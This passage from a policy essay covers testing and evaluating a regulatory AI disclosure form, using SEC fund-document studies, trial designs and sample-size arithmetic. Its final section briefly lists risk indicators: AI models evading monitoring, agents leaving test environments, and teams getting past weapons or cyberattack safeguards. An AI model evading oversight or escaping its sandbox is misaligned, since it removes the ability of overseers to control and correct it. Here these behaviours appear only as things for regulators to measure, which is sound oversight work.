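The first three outcomes usually happen in that order, but the fourth, a change in the developer's conduct, can happen without them. A developer may fix a fault because it doesn't want to publish the failure rate, even if hardly anyone would have read it. The regulator therefore has to measure conduct separately, even if few people open the form.

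### How the SEC tested fund documents

The SEC has often hired researchers to show fund documents to investors. For Siegel & Gale's *Investor Testing of Selected Mutual Fund Annual Reports (Revised)* (2012), 105 investors each read one of four annual reports at home, and 400 others saw extracts online. The firm, which specializes in simplifying documents, gave each section two scores. The Comprehension Index was the average percentage of correct answers to factual questions. The Perception Index converted ratings for qualities such as clarity and usefulness from a five-point scale to a 100-point one:

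Perception score = (average rating − 1) × 25

The two scores could differ widely. Many of the home readers answered questions about the financial statements correctly, but most did not find that section easy to understand. They read the reports because the researchers asked them to, and nobody had to choose a fund afterwards, so the study could measure only the second of the four outcomes.

Even comprehension is hard to measure. In Siegel+Gale's *Investor Research Report* (2012), 600 people read a notice about extra payments that brokers receive from funds. Almost two thirds correctly agreed that a broker could get such payments after the customer's initial purchase. But just one third rejected the statement that brokers get them only at the time of purchase, which tests the same fact. Between 43% and 48% said they were "extremely likely" to take various steps to find out more, though an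 online survey can't show how many would do so.

When the SEC proposed short shareholder reports in 2020, its staff had not tested the specific changes on investors. CFA Institute (2020), a professional association for investment analysts, asked the SEC to test them, either before adopting the rule or in a study afterwards. It also warned against relying on surveys by companies with an interest in the result. The section on investor preferences in the SEC's final rule relies largely on what people said they liked.

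More recent experiments by SEC staff and academics did measure choices. In *Jargon in Consumer Information*, Chin, Scholl and VanEpps (2026) replaced technical fee names with plainer ones, such as "upfront sales charge" for "front-end load". People who saw both sets of terms matched, on average, 1.31 of the five old names to the right definitions, and 2.41 of the new ones.

In a separate experiment, 500 people chose between two funds in each of five situations. Those who saw the old names made 3.25 good choices on average, and those who saw the new names made 3.46. People who already owned investments showed no clear improvement. In the situation that depended on a "redemption fee", a charge for selling soon after buying, the new name "short-term fee" reduced correct choices from 86% to 73%. Yet more people could define the new name than the old one, so anyone relying only on a comprehension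 test would have approved a change that made this choice worse.

In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Dollars*, Scholl, Craig and Chin had people divide $10,000 among S&P 500 funds. Some saw charts of how each fund's fees compared with those of similar funds. In the largest experiment, with 3,907 people, the charts cut average yearly fees from $39.44 to $29.52. In a smaller one, people with charts paid $32.74 on average, people who saw only the expense ratio beside each fund's name paid $37.87, and people with only prospectuses paid $40.56. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. The chart and expense-ratio groups rated fees about equally important, so asking people what mattered to them would have missed the advantage of the charts.

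In *An experiment on information presentation and investor mutual fund selection* (2023), people put nearly 27% more money into the cheapest fund when they saw fees in a table instead of a graph. Charts don't always work better than tables, so a regulator needs to test the exact layout it plans to require.

The U.S. Code lets the SEC run temporary testing programs but doesn't require it to run one before each new disclosure rule. The *SEC Disclosure Effectiveness Testing Act*, a 2019 House bill, would have required the SEC to test new documents meant for ordinary investors. The version the House Financial Services Committee (2019) described also covered some rules already in force. A law creating an AI disclosure form could require testing both before and after the form is adopted.

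### A trial with business buyers

The participants should be people who buy software for hospitals, banks and other businesses, with only one from each organization so that colleagues can't discuss the test. Each chooses one of ten AI models to summarize 100,000 patient notes a year. The researchers hide the models' names because they would learn little about the documents from a buyer who just trusts a famous developer.

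The researchers randomly assign each buyer to one of three groups. The first gets a full system card for each of ten models, the second gets a two-page summary for each, and the third gets one table comparing all ten. The researchers test the models themselves and put the same key results in all three formats. Otherwise, the table might do better only because the system cards omitted a failure rate.

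To score the choices, the trial needs a best answer, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment with nearly identical index funds. Suppose the buyers know that each faulty summary costs $20 to correct. The figures for four of the ten models might be:

| Model | Puzzle score | Yearly price | Failure rate | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 61% | $20,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
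| B | 94% | $12,000 | 2.0% | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| C | 70% | $18,000 | 1.5% | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| D | 88% | $34,000 | 0.4% | $8,000 | $42,000 |

The buyers see the scores, prices and failure rates, but have to work out the last two columns themselves. Model A is the best choice if the other six cost more. Someone who looks only at the price or the puzzle score will pick B, and someone who looks only at the failure rate will pick D. Each buyer could start with a bonus of $300 and lose $10 for every $1,000 that the chosen model costs above the minimum, so a buyer who chose B would keep $80.

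The main outcome is the share of buyers who choose a model other than the best one. The researchers should also record how much worse off each wrong choice leaves the buyer.

The buyers have a week and receive a link to the documents along with each developer's sales page. They don't have to open anything, so the trial can also measure the first outcome. The factual questions come after the choice, because buyers who were asked about failure rates beforehand would know to look for them. The analysis must include everyone in each group, even those who never opened the documents. Buyers who open a 70-page card are probably more careful than average, and counting only them would make the card look better than it is.

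A second task could test whether the table has side effects. Buyers could choose between a model with no failures in 50 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and a model with 20 failures in 10,000. If the table leads more buyers to choose the barely tested model, the regulator should redesign it before requiring anyone to use it.

### How many buyers the trial needs

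With ten models and one best answer, a buyer choosing at random would be wrong 90% of the time. Suppose buyers with full system cards do no better than that, and the regulator would consider the table worthwhile if it cut poor choices to 80%. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of poor choices. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.90 and 0.80, the formula gives

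n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

Each group needs about 200 people, or 600 for the whole trial. To compare all three pairs of groups while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the regulator needs about 260 people per group.

| Fall in poor choices | People needed per group |
|---|---:|
| From 90% to 70% | About 60 |
| From 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| From 90% to 85% | About 680 |

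The summary prospectus experiment had 62 people per group. A trial of that size would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. Combining the two summary groups, as Beshears and colleagues did, would raise the chance to about 48%.

They measured average fees instead of the share of poor choices, so these percentages don't apply directly to their result. Their own margins of error are a better guide to what they could have missed. For people investing for a year, the results are compatible with the summary cutting fees on the stock portfolio by up to 0.14 percentage points or raising them by up to 0.76. On the bond portfolio, the limits are a cut of 0.58 points and a rise of 0.24. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large saving on stock funds, but much weaker evidence against one on bond funds.

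### After the form takes effect

A trial can't show what busy companies will do in an ordinary year, or whether developers will respond to the form. But comparing the years before and after adoption would be misleading, because models are improving quickly anyway. OpenAI's models, for instance, became much better at resisting hidden malicious instructions without any such form. The regulator needs a comparison group that isn't yet subject to the rule.

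There are too few developers to create a useful comparison group by staggering the start date. If three of six were chosen at random to start first, there would be only 20 possible early groups. Even if all three improved more than every developer in the later group, that result would occur by chance one time in 20 if the form had no effect. A size threshold has the same problem, because few companies have revenue close to California's $500 million limit. Those well above it also differ from those below in many other ways.

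There are far more customers to study. Developers could send the comparison table to half of their business customers in January and the other half in July, choosing the halves at random. Suppose the regulator follows customers whose current model does badly on their kind of work, and counts how many switch, restrict its use or renegotiate:

| Customers | Six months before January | January to June | Change |
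|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Table in January | 5% | 11% | +6 points |
| Table in July | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is three percentage points. The true effect could be larger, because the table is public and some of the July group will have found it early. Another test would require developers to send the table only to customers spending more than $100,000 a year. Companies that spend $99,000 and $101,000 should be much alike, so a sudden difference in behavior at the threshold would probably come from the table.

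Neither method can measure how disclosure changes developers' conduct, because a developer that fixes its model fixes it for both groups. To measure that, the regulator could introduce the table's rows in stages. An outside body would run 12 standard tests on every model but publish the results of only six, chosen at random, in the first year. There are 924 ways to choose six rows from 12, so luck is much less likely to explain a large difference. If failure rates fall by 40% on the published tests and 25% on the others, publication has probably made developers work harder on the published ones. They may have taken that effort from the unpublished tests, so the regulator should also check whether progress there has slowed. The regulator would see all 12 results, and any that showed a serious danger would go into the public table immediately.

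The form should also take effect on a different date from other AI rules. Ontario's securities regulator described a Canadian study of the combined effects of several fee and disclosure reforms (OSC, 2019). Such a study may show that the reforms helped overall without showing which ones to keep.

### When to revise or repeal the rule

The regulator should publish its criteria before it sees the results, so that neither it nor the developers can choose a convenient standard afterwards.

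| Result after two years | Response |
|---|---|
| Few business buyers open the form | Deliver it with the price quote or contract |
| Buyers open it but misread it | Rewrite it and repeat the trial |
| Buyers chase the headline score and end up with more failures | Move or remove that score at once |
| Published results improve but results on secret questions don't | Replace the tests |
| Buyers ignore it but developers fix more faults | Keep the published results and shorten the rest |
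| Only evaluators and officials use it | Drop the summary for buyers and keep the filing |
| The study rules out a worthwhile effect on anyone | Repeal it |

A study that finds no effect doesn't by itself justify repealing the form, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Suppose developers make 48 filings a year at $1 million each, 50,000 businesses choose a model each year, and a better choice saves a business $20,000. The savings cover the cost of the filings if 2,400 businesses, or 4.8%, choose a better model because of the form. If the plausible range for the effect is −1 to 3 percentage points, the savings to buyers can't cover the cost. If the range is −3 to 9, they might, and the regulator should collect more data.

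Companies will readily provide evidence of the costs. In a 2025 survey reported in ICI's *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right*, 71% of fund managers said the SEC's short reports had raised their implementation costs. The regulator has to plan how to measure the benefits, or its review may have good figures only for the costs.

### Why disasters can't be the measure

The form's most important purpose may be to make a catastrophe less likely, but the regulator can't test this by counting catastrophes. If the yearly chance were one in 1,000 and the form halved it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 99.0% to 99.5%, so ten such years would be almost no evidence of whether the form worked. A single catastrophe wouldn't prove that the form had failed, either.

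The regulator can instead track events that are more common and could lead to a disaster:

- how often a model evades monitoring when outside testers ask it to
- how long a team with a fixed budget needs to get past the safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks
- how often agents leave their test environment, under one definition for all developers
- how many days pass before the developer notices, and how many more before it fixes the weakness

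Counts of reported incidents can rise even when incidents fall, because a developer may start reporting a larger share of them. If a developer has 20 incidents and reports half, the public sees 10. If the form leads it to prevent five of those incidents and report 80% of the remaining 15, the public sees 12. Outside tests that use the same effort each year avoid this problem, and dates of discovery help show whether a developer is looking harder for incidents.

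Even if these signs improve, a catastrophe may not have become less likely, because the models may also have become more capable. The regulator should therefore report the models' capabilities beside each sign.
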